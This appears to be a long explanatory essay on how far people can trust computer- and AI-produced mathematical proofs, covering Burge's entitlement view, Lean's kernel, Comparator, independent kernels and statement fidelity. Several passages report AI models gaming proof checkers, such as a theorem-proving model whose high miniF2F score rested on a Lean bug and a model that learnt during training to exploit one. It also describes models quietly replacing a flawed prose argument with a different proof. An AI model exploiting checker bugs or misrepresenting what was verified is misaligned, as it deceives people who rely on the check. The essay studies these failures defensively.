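Secco and Pereira suggest that people can survey the proof in another way, by understanding the rules for testing a configuration and seeing why passing every test would prove the theorem, even though they can't carry out all the tests. This understanding is useful because the reader then knows what the program was supposed to do, but she still doesn't know whether the program did it.

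### Trusting a program as one trusts memory

Tyler Burge argued in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998) that trust in a program need not rest on a premise about its reliability. Duede and Davey explain his argument by comparing the program with memory. A mathematician in the middle of a proof wonders whether she has already proved a lemma, remembers that she has, and carries on without testing her memory. "My memory is reliable" is not a premise of her proof. If it were, mathematical papers would contain claims about their authors' memories. She infers the theorem from the reasoning she remembers, and her memory only gives her access to that reasoning.

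Burge calls this sort of support an entitlement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* explains that people can be entitled to a belief without understanding what entitles them to it. Burge thinks we are also entitled to believe other people. *Sincerity and the Reliabilty of Testimony* (Graham 2016) gives the example of a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane, Washington, and that its weather is nothing like Seattle's. You have no particular evidence that she is trustworthy, and none that she isn't. On Burge's view, you may believe her unless you have a reason not to. He argues that speech is a sign of thought, that thought is a sign of a rational source, and that we can rely on rational sources to present the truth.

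He extends this entitlement to the printout of the four-colour program. In Duede and Davey's version, it depends on four conditions:

- The users understand what the output claims.
- The program carries out reasoning that people could do themselves, and its users know how it does so. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent. Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which configuration the computer was considering and what it was checking.
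- Tests have established that the computer and program really work in this way.
- The users have no reason to think that anything has gone wrong.

They don't need separate evidence that the computer was working properly during the run. But they lose the entitlement if they learn that it malfunctioned, unless they have other grounds for the result. The same would presumably be true if a second program gave a different result and no one could explain why.

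The comparison with memory is weakest at the third condition. Duede and Davey say that people don't have to test their memory before relying on it, but they accept that Appel and Haken had to test their program. They answer that the tests only show that the computer can do our reasoning for us, and that the reasoning itself supports the theorem. This answer explains why "computers are reliable" is not a premise of the proof. But if nobody would be entitled to trust the program without the tests, then experience seems to be part of what justifies belief in the theorem.

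Burge later gave up part of his view about testimony. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think it was a large mistake to hold that belief based on someone's word could be purely a priori. A hearer has to perceive the words, so her support for the belief is always at least slightly empirical. The same seems true of a printout, which somebody has to read. He still holds that the hearer need not infer the belief from a premise about the speaker's reliability. His account therefore explains well how mathematicians can know the four-colour theorem, but it explains less convincingly how they could know it a priori.

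### A source that errs fluently

Burge's case for trusting strangers relies on the claim that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source that tends to present the truth. A language model's output is easily intelligible, but it can be just as clear and well organised when the argument is wrong. If a model often makes fluent mistakes, its fluency is poor evidence that what it says is true. A reader who knows this also has a specific reason for doubt, so the default entitlement to believe what one is told does not apply.

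*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a related loss of trust among readers of mathematical papers. A paper used to be evidence that its author had engaged with the mathematics, and readers seldom questioned this. Now they may suspect that a model generated all of it. If a paper written entirely by AI were identical to one written without AI, its proofs would be just as correct, but only readers of the paper written without AI could presume that somebody had worked through the argument.

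Duede and Davey object to relying on language models mainly because the models are opaque. Researchers understand the procedure that trains a neural network, but they generally can't say how the trained network gets from a question to its answer. Burge had considered a similar case, a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can understand. If the genius has been right often enough, we have an inductive reason to believe the next claim, but not the entitlement that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey add that such a record, however good, cannot give us mathematical knowledge.

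They may be too strict here, unless "mathematical knowledge" means only the kind that comes from a proof. People learn a great deal from sources they can't follow. But a good record may be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a network has judged 1,000 test configurations without a mistake, and we then use it on Appel and Haken's 1,834. A network that errs in 0.3% of cases would still pass that test about one time in twenty. We should expect it to make five or six mistakes among the 1,834, and a single configuration wrongly judged reducible would leave a gap in the proof. The record also comes from problems whose answers somebody already knew, while mathematicians most want help with unsolved problems, which may be harder in ways the test did not cover.

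### Finding a proof and checking it

None of this matters much if the reader can check the result without relying on its source, as with Cole's factors. *Looking for Busy Beavers* (De Mol, 2012) excludes such cases from its definition of a computer-assisted proof. If a computer finds a counterexample to a conjecture and a person can easily check it, that person can refute the conjecture without trusting the computer.

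Duede and Davey give a recent example involving a language model. A cap set is a collection of equal-length lists of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three different lists have a sum divisible by 3 in every position. For lists of length eight, the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496 lists. Researchers had a language model write programs that construct cap sets, scored the results, and gave good programs back to the model to improve. Eventually one program produced a cap set of 512 lists.

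Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily check this set. For each pair of lists, she could work out the one list that would bring their sum to zero and make sure that it isn't in the set. But 512 lists make 130,816 pairs, so unless she can exploit some pattern in the set, she will probably write a short program to do the checking. She then has to trust her program instead of the language model.

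The same approach can work for a proof that is too long for anyone to read. The language model writes a formal proof, and a separate program checks it. Duede and Davey imagine a checker whose users could say, for example, that it is now confirming that step 15,435 correctly applies a particular rule of inference. The checker is transparent even though the model is not. On their view, its approval can give us a priori knowledge of the theorem. If Burge's later doubts are sound, we should probably call the knowledge partly empirical, but it does not depend on the language model's record.

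This requires the model to produce a proof that the checker can read. If it only reports that it has found one, Duede and Davey think we have at most inductive grounds for believing it. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu, 2025) asks how we could trust a program that reports having searched a huge number of possibilities when nobody can inspect the search or usefully sample it. On Duede and Davey's account, the answer depends partly on whether we understand the program. If we do, as Appel and Haken understood theirs, we may be entitled to accept its report. If we don't, we need a record of the search that a program we do understand can check.

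Mathematicians have already replaced one such search with a proof. In 1989 a long computer search found that no projective plane of order 10 exists. Such a plane would be an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line. Paulson reports that researchers have since confirmed the result using a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that there is none. The proof is far too long to read, but another program can check it, which would be impossible with only a report that a search found nothing.

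Duede has since taken a narrower view of what a checker's approval can show. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, point out that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, and people must still decide whether this statement means the same as the original theorem. Mathematicians do this partly by testing their definitions on examples. These tests can build confidence but never amount to a proof. So even if a checker gives us a priori knowledge of the formal statement, our belief that we have proved the intended theorem also rests partly on inductive evidence.

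Some researchers also expect language models to take over the checking. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that using models to write or check proofs would radically change mathematical practice, not just relieve mathematicians of tedious work. Using a model as the checker would also remove the advantage of separating checking a proof from finding it, because the checker would be as opaque as the system that found the proof.

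Even a conventional checker is transparent only to people who understand its code, and most users have never read it. They rely on what its developers and other experts say about it, so they trust those people's testimony as well as the program's verdict. Appel suggested that worried readers of the four-colour proof could instead write their own checking program, but this is realistic only if the checker is simple enough for someone else to rebuild.

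## What does a proof checker establish, and what must be trusted about it?

Lean's kernel, the part that accepts or rejects proofs, is small compared with the rest of the system, so programmers have been able to rebuild it in Rust, Haskell, COBOL and even TeX, a typesetting language.

### From source text to kernel

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
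  · exact h.left
```

Here p and q are any two propositions, and h is the assumption that both are true. The theorem is that q and p are then both true. The lines after `by` are instructions called tactics. The first splits the claim into two goals, q and p, and each of the other two proves one goal from h.

When Lean runs the tactics, they build a proof term, an expression that contains the whole proof:

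```
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

In Lean's logic a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. The rule `And.intro` turns a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". The kernel receives the statement and the proof term, and works out the term's type. Since h proves "p and q", `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p, so the whole term proves "q and p". That matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the two parts had been in the wrong order, the kernel would have computed the type "p and q" and rejected the proof.

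Sometimes the kernel has to calculate before it can tell whether two types match. Cole's equation takes one line:

```
theorem cole : 193707721 * 761838257287 = 2^67 - 1 := by decide
```

The tactic `decide` settles a claim by calculation, so the kernel does the multiplication that Cole did on the blackboard. Lean defines each natural number by adding 1 to the one before. Counting up to 2^67 − 1 that way would take more than 147 quintillion steps, so the kernel uses fast arithmetic for large numbers. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* lists this arithmetic among several features that developers added to Lean 4's kernel for speed, and says that some bugs came in with them.

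If the kernel accepts a theorem, its formal statement follows by Lean's rules from the axioms used in the proof, with every term defined as in the loaded files. The statement may still not be the one its author intended, and a reader may not learn anything from the proof. Alama and Kahle point out in *Checking proofs* that a textbook proof that √2 is irrational should convince readers and be easy to remember. Formal versions of the same proof contain so much detail that they are neither convincing nor easy to remember.

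### Why readers need not trust whatever found the proof

Gittis (2025) told other Lean users that a model he was training to prove theorems had reached 99.83% on miniF2F, a set of formally stated mathematical problems, but that all its proofs relied on the same bug. Lean's display showed no remaining goals, while the kernel rejected the finished term with an error. The bug made the score worthless, but it could not mislead anyone who checked whether the kernel had accepted the proofs.

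This separation goes back to N. G. de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who started the Automath project in the 1960s. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces proofs that a small, separate program can check. A proof term is a certificate of this kind, like Cole's factors. The tactics that produce it, or a language model that writes the tactics, can therefore be as complicated and unreliable as you like.

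In the 1970s, Robin Milner and his colleagues found another way to do this in a system called LCF. They made theorems a protected kind of data that only a few functions, one for each rule of inference, could create. Anyone could write a program to search for proofs, but it could only produce a theorem by calling those functions. Such a system can discard the proof once it has the theorem, so a sceptic may have to rerun the whole search to check it. Lean instead keeps the proof term, which another program can check later.

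Suppose someone tells you that a machine has checked a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the formal proof is far too long to read. In "How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof" (1998), Randy Pollack advised checking such a proof with a program simple enough for you to understand, and reading the theorem's statement yourself. He conceded that your belief would still depend on knowledge of the physical world, because a machine has to run the check. Tymoczko had said much the same about the four-colour theorem.

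### What readers still rely on

| What the reader relies on | What could go wrong | The check |
|---|---|---|
| The axioms | An extra axiom is false or contradicts the others | List every axiom the proof uses |
| A complete proof | A placeholder stands in for a missing part | The same list, where the placeholder appears as an axiom |
| The calculations | Compiled code gives a wrong answer that the kernel never recalculates | The same list shows that the proof used compiled code |
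| The kernel's code | A bug lets an invalid proof through | Run a second kernel that other people wrote |
| The logic | The rules themselves lead to a contradiction | Prove the logic consistent from other assumptions |
| The hardware | A fault changes the verdict | Run the check again on another machine |
| The build | Code in the file interferes with Lean while the file compiles | Build in isolation, then check the exported proof separately |
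| The displayed statement | The file changes what familiar notation means, or the theorem is missing from the output | Compare the output with a statement from a trusted file |

Lean's *Axioms* explains that an axiom is something an author postulates, and an author can postulate a falsehood. Lean itself supplies three axioms. Under `propext`, two propositions are equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as 1 and 13 on a 12-hour clock. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The theorem `swap` uses none. If an author has left a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`.

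*A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) gives a good example of such a list. A number is powerful if the square of every prime that divides it also divides it. The numbers 8 and 9 are both powerful, but Erdős conjectured that no three consecutive numbers are. Mian and Siddique proved in Lean that no such triple exists below 10¹⁴, using exactly the three standard axioms. The kernel did every calculation itself, which took about 46 hours of processor time. Mian and Siddique split the work into thousands of pieces because the kernel ran out of memory on large ones.

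Compiled code would have been much faster, but readers would then have had to trust Lean's compiler and the C compiler too. Donovan Johnson's computer search had already reached 10^22, a hundred million times as far, without a formal proof. To believe that result, readers have to trust an unpublished program and the person who ran it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a case where compiled Lean code and Lean's ordinary evaluator gave different answers, which was enough to derive a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days.

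The list of axioms printed by `#print axioms` can also be wrong. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, notes that the command is part of Lean's user interface, which may have bugs. Niels Voss added in the same discussion that a Lean file can change how the command behaves. Compiling a file can also run any program its author has put there, including a virus. The tool lean4checker reads the compiled files and rechecks their contents with the kernel. According to Lean's documentation, this catches proofs that bypassed the kernel, but the tool still relies on the compiled files having the right structure. For the most suspicious cases, Voss recommended checking the proof on a separate machine that has never run the author's code.

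None of these tools helps if the reader misreads the theorem. In May 2025 Rute gave an example that appeared on screen as a plainly false equation but passed all the official checks. The file had changed what one of the symbols meant, so the kernel had made no mistake. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk coined the term "Pollack-consistency" for the related requirement that a proof assistant be able to read back the formulas it prints without changing their meaning.

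### How Comparator checks a proof from a stranger

Rute wanted an official tool that would compare a submitted proof with a reference statement. Lean's developers have since built one for competitions in which language models submit proofs. Lean's *Comparator* works with two files. The user writes or approves a Challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves a gap for the proof. Somebody else supplies a Solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then does the following:

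1. It builds each file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can change on the computer, and exports the results.
2. It confirms that the theorem's statement is the same in both exports, along with every definition the statement uses.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms that the user has permitted, normally the three standard ones.
4. It passes the whole Solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda, a second kernel written in Rust.

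If every step succeeds, the Solution proves the statement in the Challenge file from the permitted axioms. The documentation gives six assumptions behind this guarantee:

- The user controls or trusts the Challenge file, everything it imports, and the project's build settings.
- The user has not already compiled the Solution or any other suspect file, since its code might have altered the Challenge.
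- The sandbox and export programs are in place.
- The sandbox works, and the Solution does not escape from it. This includes trusting the operating system and the hardware.
- Lean's kernel is correct or, if nanoda also runs, at least one of the two kernels is.
- The user is not running Comparator with special privileges.

Some challenges require the solver to supply a definition as well as a proof. If the definition is meant to give the answer to whether a conjecture is true, for instance, the solver could just restate the conjecture. The resulting theorem would be correct but useless. Comparator cannot rule this out, so the documentation requires a further check of such answers, possibly by a person.

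### Independent kernels and the Arena

A careful user can meet most of Comparator's assumptions, but care alone cannot ensure that the kernel is correct. Lean's developers therefore encourage other people to write kernels, because if two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one is wrong.

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test of these programs. In its results table, a raised hand marks invalid proofs, which a checker should reject, and a thumbs-up marks valid proofs, which it should accept. A shrug marks odd cases where either answer is acceptable. For the first two groups, the columns count how often each checker answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer, which includes crashes and timeouts.

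The ranking depends first on how many invalid proofs a checker accepted, and only then on how many valid ones it rejected. This order makes sense, because accepting an invalid proof can give people a false theorem, while rejecting a valid one only costs them time. In the round under way in late November 2026, the Arena ran 36 checkers on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. These are some of the results:

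| Checker | Invalid proofs: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid proofs: accepted / rejected / declined | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 33.7 minutes |
| nano-lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 63 seconds |
| nanoda | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 16 minutes |
| Lean4Lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40.3 minutes |
| mini | 76 / 0 / 21 | 105 / 0 / 45 | did not finish |
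| nanoclo-fortran | 91 / 6 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | did not finish |

Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted none of the invalid proofs, and the other nine accepted between one and six. A checker can avoid accepting invalid proofs by declining the hard ones, as mini's results show, so all three numbers matter. The checkers also aren't all independent. For instance, kefir and kefir-wasm are two builds of the same version of one program.

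A perfect score shows only that a checker avoids the mistakes somebody thought to test for. Carneiro argues that testing is best at finding common faults with small effects. Bugs that let a checker accept an invalid proof are rare and tend to be in places where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong.

When Rute proposed his tool, Chris Bailey objected that rechecking everything was too slow for training a language model, though it suited research papers and claims of major results. The official kernel still takes about half an hour to check all of Mathlib, but nano-lean takes about a minute, so slowness is now a weaker reason to skip the check.

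### Proving that a checker is correct

People can also try to prove that a checker works. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean, a complete checker for Lean, in Lean itself, because people can also use Lean to prove things about programs. He states Lean's rules formally, then tries to prove that each function in the checker accepts only what the rules allow. The work has exposed one bug in the official kernel that could have let through an invalid proof, which the developers have fixed.

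The proof is unfinished. Carneiro has verified some representative functions, but he has not yet settled the rules for inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. The proof also depends on several results that he now calls conjectures. He had published a prose proof of some of them, but one of its lemmas was wrong. One of the conjectures says that any two types of the same expression are equal. He still believes it, and he has other ways to show that Lean's logic is consistent without relying on it.

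A finished proof would show that the program follows Lean's rules, but not that those rules can never lead to a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So if Lean's rules are consistent, proving this within Lean requires added assumptions. If the rules are inconsistent, Lean can prove anything, including that they are consistent. A proof in Lean of Lean's own consistency, with no added assumptions, would therefore show that the rules are inconsistent.

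People can still prove the rules consistent by assuming more. Carneiro did so for an earlier version of Lean, assuming the standard axioms of set theory and that, for every whole number *n*, there are *n* inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms, if consistent, cannot prove they exist. Readers who accept these assumptions have good reason to trust that version's rules. Lean 4 has added features that the proof does not directly cover, though later work covers some of them.

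In 2006, John Harrison got around Gödel's obstacle in two ways for HOL Light, another proof assistant. He first used HOL Light to prove that its logic is consistent without the axiom that an infinite collection exists. He then added a stronger axiom to HOL Light and used the extended system to prove that the full original logic is consistent.

Gödel's theorem also affects how one writes a checker in Lean. To define a program in the usual way, an author has to prove that it always stops. For a checker of Lean's own proofs, this would probably take assumptions about as strong as those needed to prove Lean consistent. The proof would fail anyway, because evaluating some expressions in Lean's logic never ends. Lean4Lean therefore stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls. This limit may make it fail to accept a valid proof but doesn't make it accept an invalid one, and it is high enough for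 all of Mathlib.

The proof about Lean4Lean also risks circularity, because it is itself a Lean proof that some kernel has to check. A kernel that accepted everything would accept that proof too, so it is better to use a kernel that shares little code with Lean4Lean. Anyone can confirm a bug found while writing the proof by looking at the faulty code, without trusting a kernel. Writing the proofs for MetaRocq, a similar project for the proof assistant Rocq, also exposed a bug.

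### The kernel bugs of 2026

According to Carneiro, nobody ever reported a bug that let Lean 3's kernel accept an invalid proof. Lean 4 has had such bugs, including several that people found in quick succession in the summer of 2026.

In July, Patrick Hulin found a bug that could make Lean accept bad proofs, with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes on Lean version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), exploiting it requires a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to make Lean accept bad proofs, and the bug did not affect Comparator.

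Six days later the developers fixed a more serious bug, which Ramana Kumar had found. The kernel omitted a check on certain inductive types, and a proof that exploited this could also pass Comparator. Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had recently had an unrelated one. According to the version 4.32.2 notes (Lean, 2026), Kumar showed that a single invalid proof could exploit both bugs.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, by Lean's developers, discusses the timing of the two bug reports. The report and fix for the nanoda bug came only a week before the report about Lean's kernel. Kumar thought this was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the language model involved had seen the nanoda report. Another developer suggested that both bugs came to light then because models had become good enough to find them.

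Lean4Lean also had the kernel bug. In the postmortem excerpt at skybrian-links, the developers trace this to its code for inductive types, which was ported from existing code. Carneiro deliberately kept Lean4Lean close to the official kernel so that a proof about one would be strong evidence about the other, but this also means the two share mistakes. The bug was also in the part of Lean where his proof had the largest gap.

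The August notes on version 4.33.0 list five bugs that could let an invalid proof through, including the two from July, and one more possible case. Lean (2026) marks two of the five as affecting people who use Comparator without a second kernel such as nanoda.

None of the three sets of notes names an accepted theorem whose proof depended on one of these bugs. The Arena provides better evidence. It tested version 4.35.0 of the official kernel, which came out after the fixes, and that version accepted all of Mathlib. The kernel would have rejected any proof in the tested copy that relied on something the fixes now forbid, so this is good evidence that these bugs did not affect Mathlib. The test did not include the many Lean projects outside Mathlib.

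Kumar's demonstration also shows how much a second kernel helps. If each of two kernels accepts one in a thousand invalid proofs, and their errors are independent, only one in a million invalid proofs will pass both. That is excellent protection against accidents, but much weaker protection against someone searching for an invalid proof that passes, because they can keep trying and need only one.

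A model can also exploit a bug in the checker without intending to cheat. Rute points to a case from 2025 in which a DeepSeek model learnt to exploit a bug in Lean using ordinary tactics. During training, a model makes millions of attempts, and the training process rewards whatever the checker accepts. If one attempt triggers a bug that makes the checker accept an invalid proof, the model will learn to do it again.

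A second kernel still makes the search harder, since both programs must have a suitable bug at the same time. Kumar's example worked only with an older version of nanoda, whose developers had already fixed the bug, so Lean's developers advise people who check untrusted proofs to update both programs. Readers who accepted an untrusted proof before the summer of 2026 can recheck it with the current versions if they kept the proof as well as the verdict.

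## How can a reader tell that the formal statement says what was meant?

A proof checker receives only the formal text, so readers have to judge whether an accepted statement expresses what its author meant.

The Riemann hypothesis is a good test case because Mathlib states it in one line, and because, as MathWorld reports, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of it in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. If the real part of a complex number *s* is greater than 1, the function's value is an infinite sum:

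ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the zeta function to every complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2.

### The hypothesis in one line of Lean

Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* includes Mathlib's definition, which has five parts. Each arrow means "if the part before this holds, so does the part after it". In order, the parts are:

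| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ),` | For every complex number *s*, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0 →` | if the zeta function is zero at *s*, |
| `(¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →` | and *s* is not one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `s ≠ 1 →` | and *s* is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is 1/2. |

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the third part needs *n* + 1 to make the list begin at −2. The fraction 1 / 2 at the end could also mislead a newcomer. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1 / 2 would be 0 if 1 and 2 were natural numbers. Here Lean treats them as real numbers, because the real part of *s* is a real number, so the fraction is one half. A reader has to know this about Lean, since the symbols look the same either way.

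### Why the number 1 needs its own clause

At *s* = 1 the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without bound, so the zeta function has no value there. An author writing for people can leave it undefined. In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of the right type, so library authors usually have it return an arbitrary default where it is mathematically undefined. For example, 1/0 is 0 in Lean. Fungrim, an online collection of formulas, instead gives ζ(1) as an unsigned infinity.

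Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a "somewhat embarrassing episode" that this convention caused. When Loeffler first announced a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, it had no clause for *s* = 1. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that Mathlib must assign some value to ζ(1), and it was far from obvious which. If the value was 0, then 1 counted as a zero with real part 1, so the formal statement was false and someone could have "disproved the Riemann hypothesis" in a few lines of Lean.

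Nobody had chosen the value. It came out of the way the library builds the function, starting from a function Λ₀ that is finite everywhere:

Λ(*s*) = Λ₀(*s*) − 1/*s* − 1/(1 − *s*)

ζ(*s*) = π^(*s*/2) Λ(*s*) / Γ(*s*/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers. As *s* approaches 1, the term 1/(1 − *s*) grows without limit, but at *s* = 1 it becomes 1/0, which Lean defines as 0. The factor that multiplies Λ(*s*) in the second line is 1 at that point, so in Lean ζ(1) equals Λ₀(1) − 1. After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll showed that this is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

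Since that is not zero, the first version of the statement happened to be equivalent to the correct one. With the extra clause, readers don't need to know this.

### How far down a reader must go

The name `riemannZeta` stands for a construction by Loeffler and Stoll that takes about 4,200 lines of definitions and proofs, partly because it covers a much wider family of functions.

A reader can skip nearly all of it by relying on two theorems. One is that the function equals the infinite sum above whenever the real part of *s* is greater than 1. The other is that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, only one function on the complex numbers without 1 has both properties, so it doesn't matter how the library constructs it. Mathlib's *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series* added both theorems to the library,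 and its author also added the formal Riemann hypothesis.

The reader still has to know what Mathlib means by a complex number, a derivative and an infinite sum. Mathlib also assigns a default value of 0 to any infinite sum that does not converge. The sum here converges wherever the first theorem applies, so the default is never used. Neither theorem covers *s* = 1. Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* notes that the construction assigns a value there, although mathematically there is none.

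Every reader has to stop checking definitions at some point. A sensible place to stop is a definition that many people use for other purposes, such as Mathlib's complex numbers, because a mistake there would probably have broken many other proofs.

### Ways for a statement to go wrong

Default values can cause more serious problems than they did at *s* = 1. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to defining *n* as the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, since every *n* is *n* + 0. But Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore accepts the definition with *n* equal to 0, and an author can then prove theorems about *n* even though no number meets the intended definition.

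A theorem is also true, whatever its conclusion, if nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Suppose someone formalising the Riemann hypothesis means to require that the real part of *s* is greater than 0, but writes 1 instead. Mathlib contains a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part 1 or more, so the resulting theorem is true and has a short proof, but it doesn't apply to any zero. This kind of mistake is harder to notice in a long theorem, because two hypotheses may each look reasonable and still contradict each other. An author can rule it out by giving an example that satisfies all the hypotheses. For the correct statement, the zero near 1/2 + 14.13*i* is such an example.

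Changing the order of "for every" and "there is" can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. "There is a number of colours that is enough for every map" takes real work to prove, but "For every map there is a number of colours that is enough" is trivial because each country can have its own colour. Changing a constant can also make a theorem much easier to prove. Heawood gave a short proof in 1890 that five colours are always enough, so if a formal statement had 5 where the author meant 4, a correct proof of it would be far easier to find.

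Names can mislead as well:

```
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := n % 2 = 1

theorem infinitely_many_primes :
  ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, N < p ∧ IsPrime p
```

`n % 2` is the remainder when *n* is divided by 2, so this definition counts 9 and 15 as prime. The theorem is that there are infinitely many odd numbers, which is easy to prove because 2*N* + 1 is odd and larger than *N*. The kernel doesn't check whether a name matches its definition, so a person has to read the definition to find the error.

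Notation can hide a change even from someone who reads the statement Lean displays, as Rute showed with his plainly false equation. Wiedijk called a proof assistant Pollack-inconsistent if a user can prove a theorem that the system displays as a falsehood. Pollack-consistency would not help with `IsPrime`, because the theorem would still be about odd numbers even if Lean displayed it correctly.

### The right statement with a different proof

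According to Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, statement fidelity requires a formal statement to have the same objects, hypotheses and conclusion as the original claim, including every number, and the same quantifiers in the same order. Everything the claim assumes to exist must also exist. A formal proof has argument fidelity as well if it follows the same argument as the prose proof. A reader needs only statement fidelity to learn whether a theorem is true, but also needs argument fidelity to learn whether its published proof is right.

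Bastounis and colleagues show how easily the two can come apart. They take the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and offer this proof:

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² ≥ 0, since both factors are non-negative.

Both claims in the proof are wrong. At *x* = 0, the left side is 1 but the product is −1, and *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument in Lean. The model returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The theorem is true and Lean accepted the new proof, but the prose proof was still false.

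In another test, they gave the model a correct proof about symmetric matrices that began by changing to more convenient coordinates. The model returned a Lean proof that left out that step and reached the result directly. The new proof was valid, but Lean had not checked the original argument.

We should expect both results from the usual procedure. An AI system tries a translation, runs Lean, and revises the proof until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal theorem, so a repaired or replaced argument counts as success. If the prose proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

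### The mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of these equations can break down in finite time. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that about ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI described the Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the code with the paper and found that they differ in places.

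One difference between the paper and the Lean version concerns an equation on a torus, a surface on which both coordinates wrap around. The proof requires a bound showing that the equation's solution does not vary too sharply. In the paper, a bound on the equation's input *F* and its first *m* + 4 derivatives gives a bound on the solution and its first *m* derivatives. The Lean version requires a bound on *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*.

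The extra derivative comes from a slightly different calculation. Both versions break *F* into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers *k*:

1. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of wave *k* is at most about |*k*|^−(*m*+4).
2. Solving the equation can multiply that size by |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives of the solution multiplies it by |*k*|^*m*.
3. This leaves |*k*|^−3, and adding these up over all pairs of whole numbers gives a finite total.

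With *m* + 5 derivatives, the same calculation leaves |*k*|^−4, which also has a finite total. With *m* + 3, it leaves |*k*|^−2, which has an infinite total, so the paper's figure is the smallest whole number for which this method works.

The Lean estimate is weaker because it assumes more about *F* and gives the same kind of bound, so it doesn't confirm the paper's estimate. But the difference need not matter for the final theorem, because *F* is smooth and so has derivatives of every order. The Lean proof of that theorem uses *m* + 5 derivatives.

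The second difference is in a bound involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean proof uses different inequalities and reaches a bound with an extra quantity, and neither bound obviously implies the other. The Lean version is stronger in one way, since it holds at every moment and the paper's only at almost every moment.

Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they take no position on whether the prose proof is correct. They object to treating Lean's acceptance of the formal proof as a check on the prose proof, and the two examples support that objection well. They think the paper and the code probably differ elsewhere too.

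To find the differences, they asked GPT-6 Astra to compare parts of the paper with the Lean code, and it answered in about three minutes each time. They told the model that they suspected a mistranslation, which could have encouraged it to report one that wasn't there. They then checked its answers by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. Models may therefore help quickly find places that a person should check.

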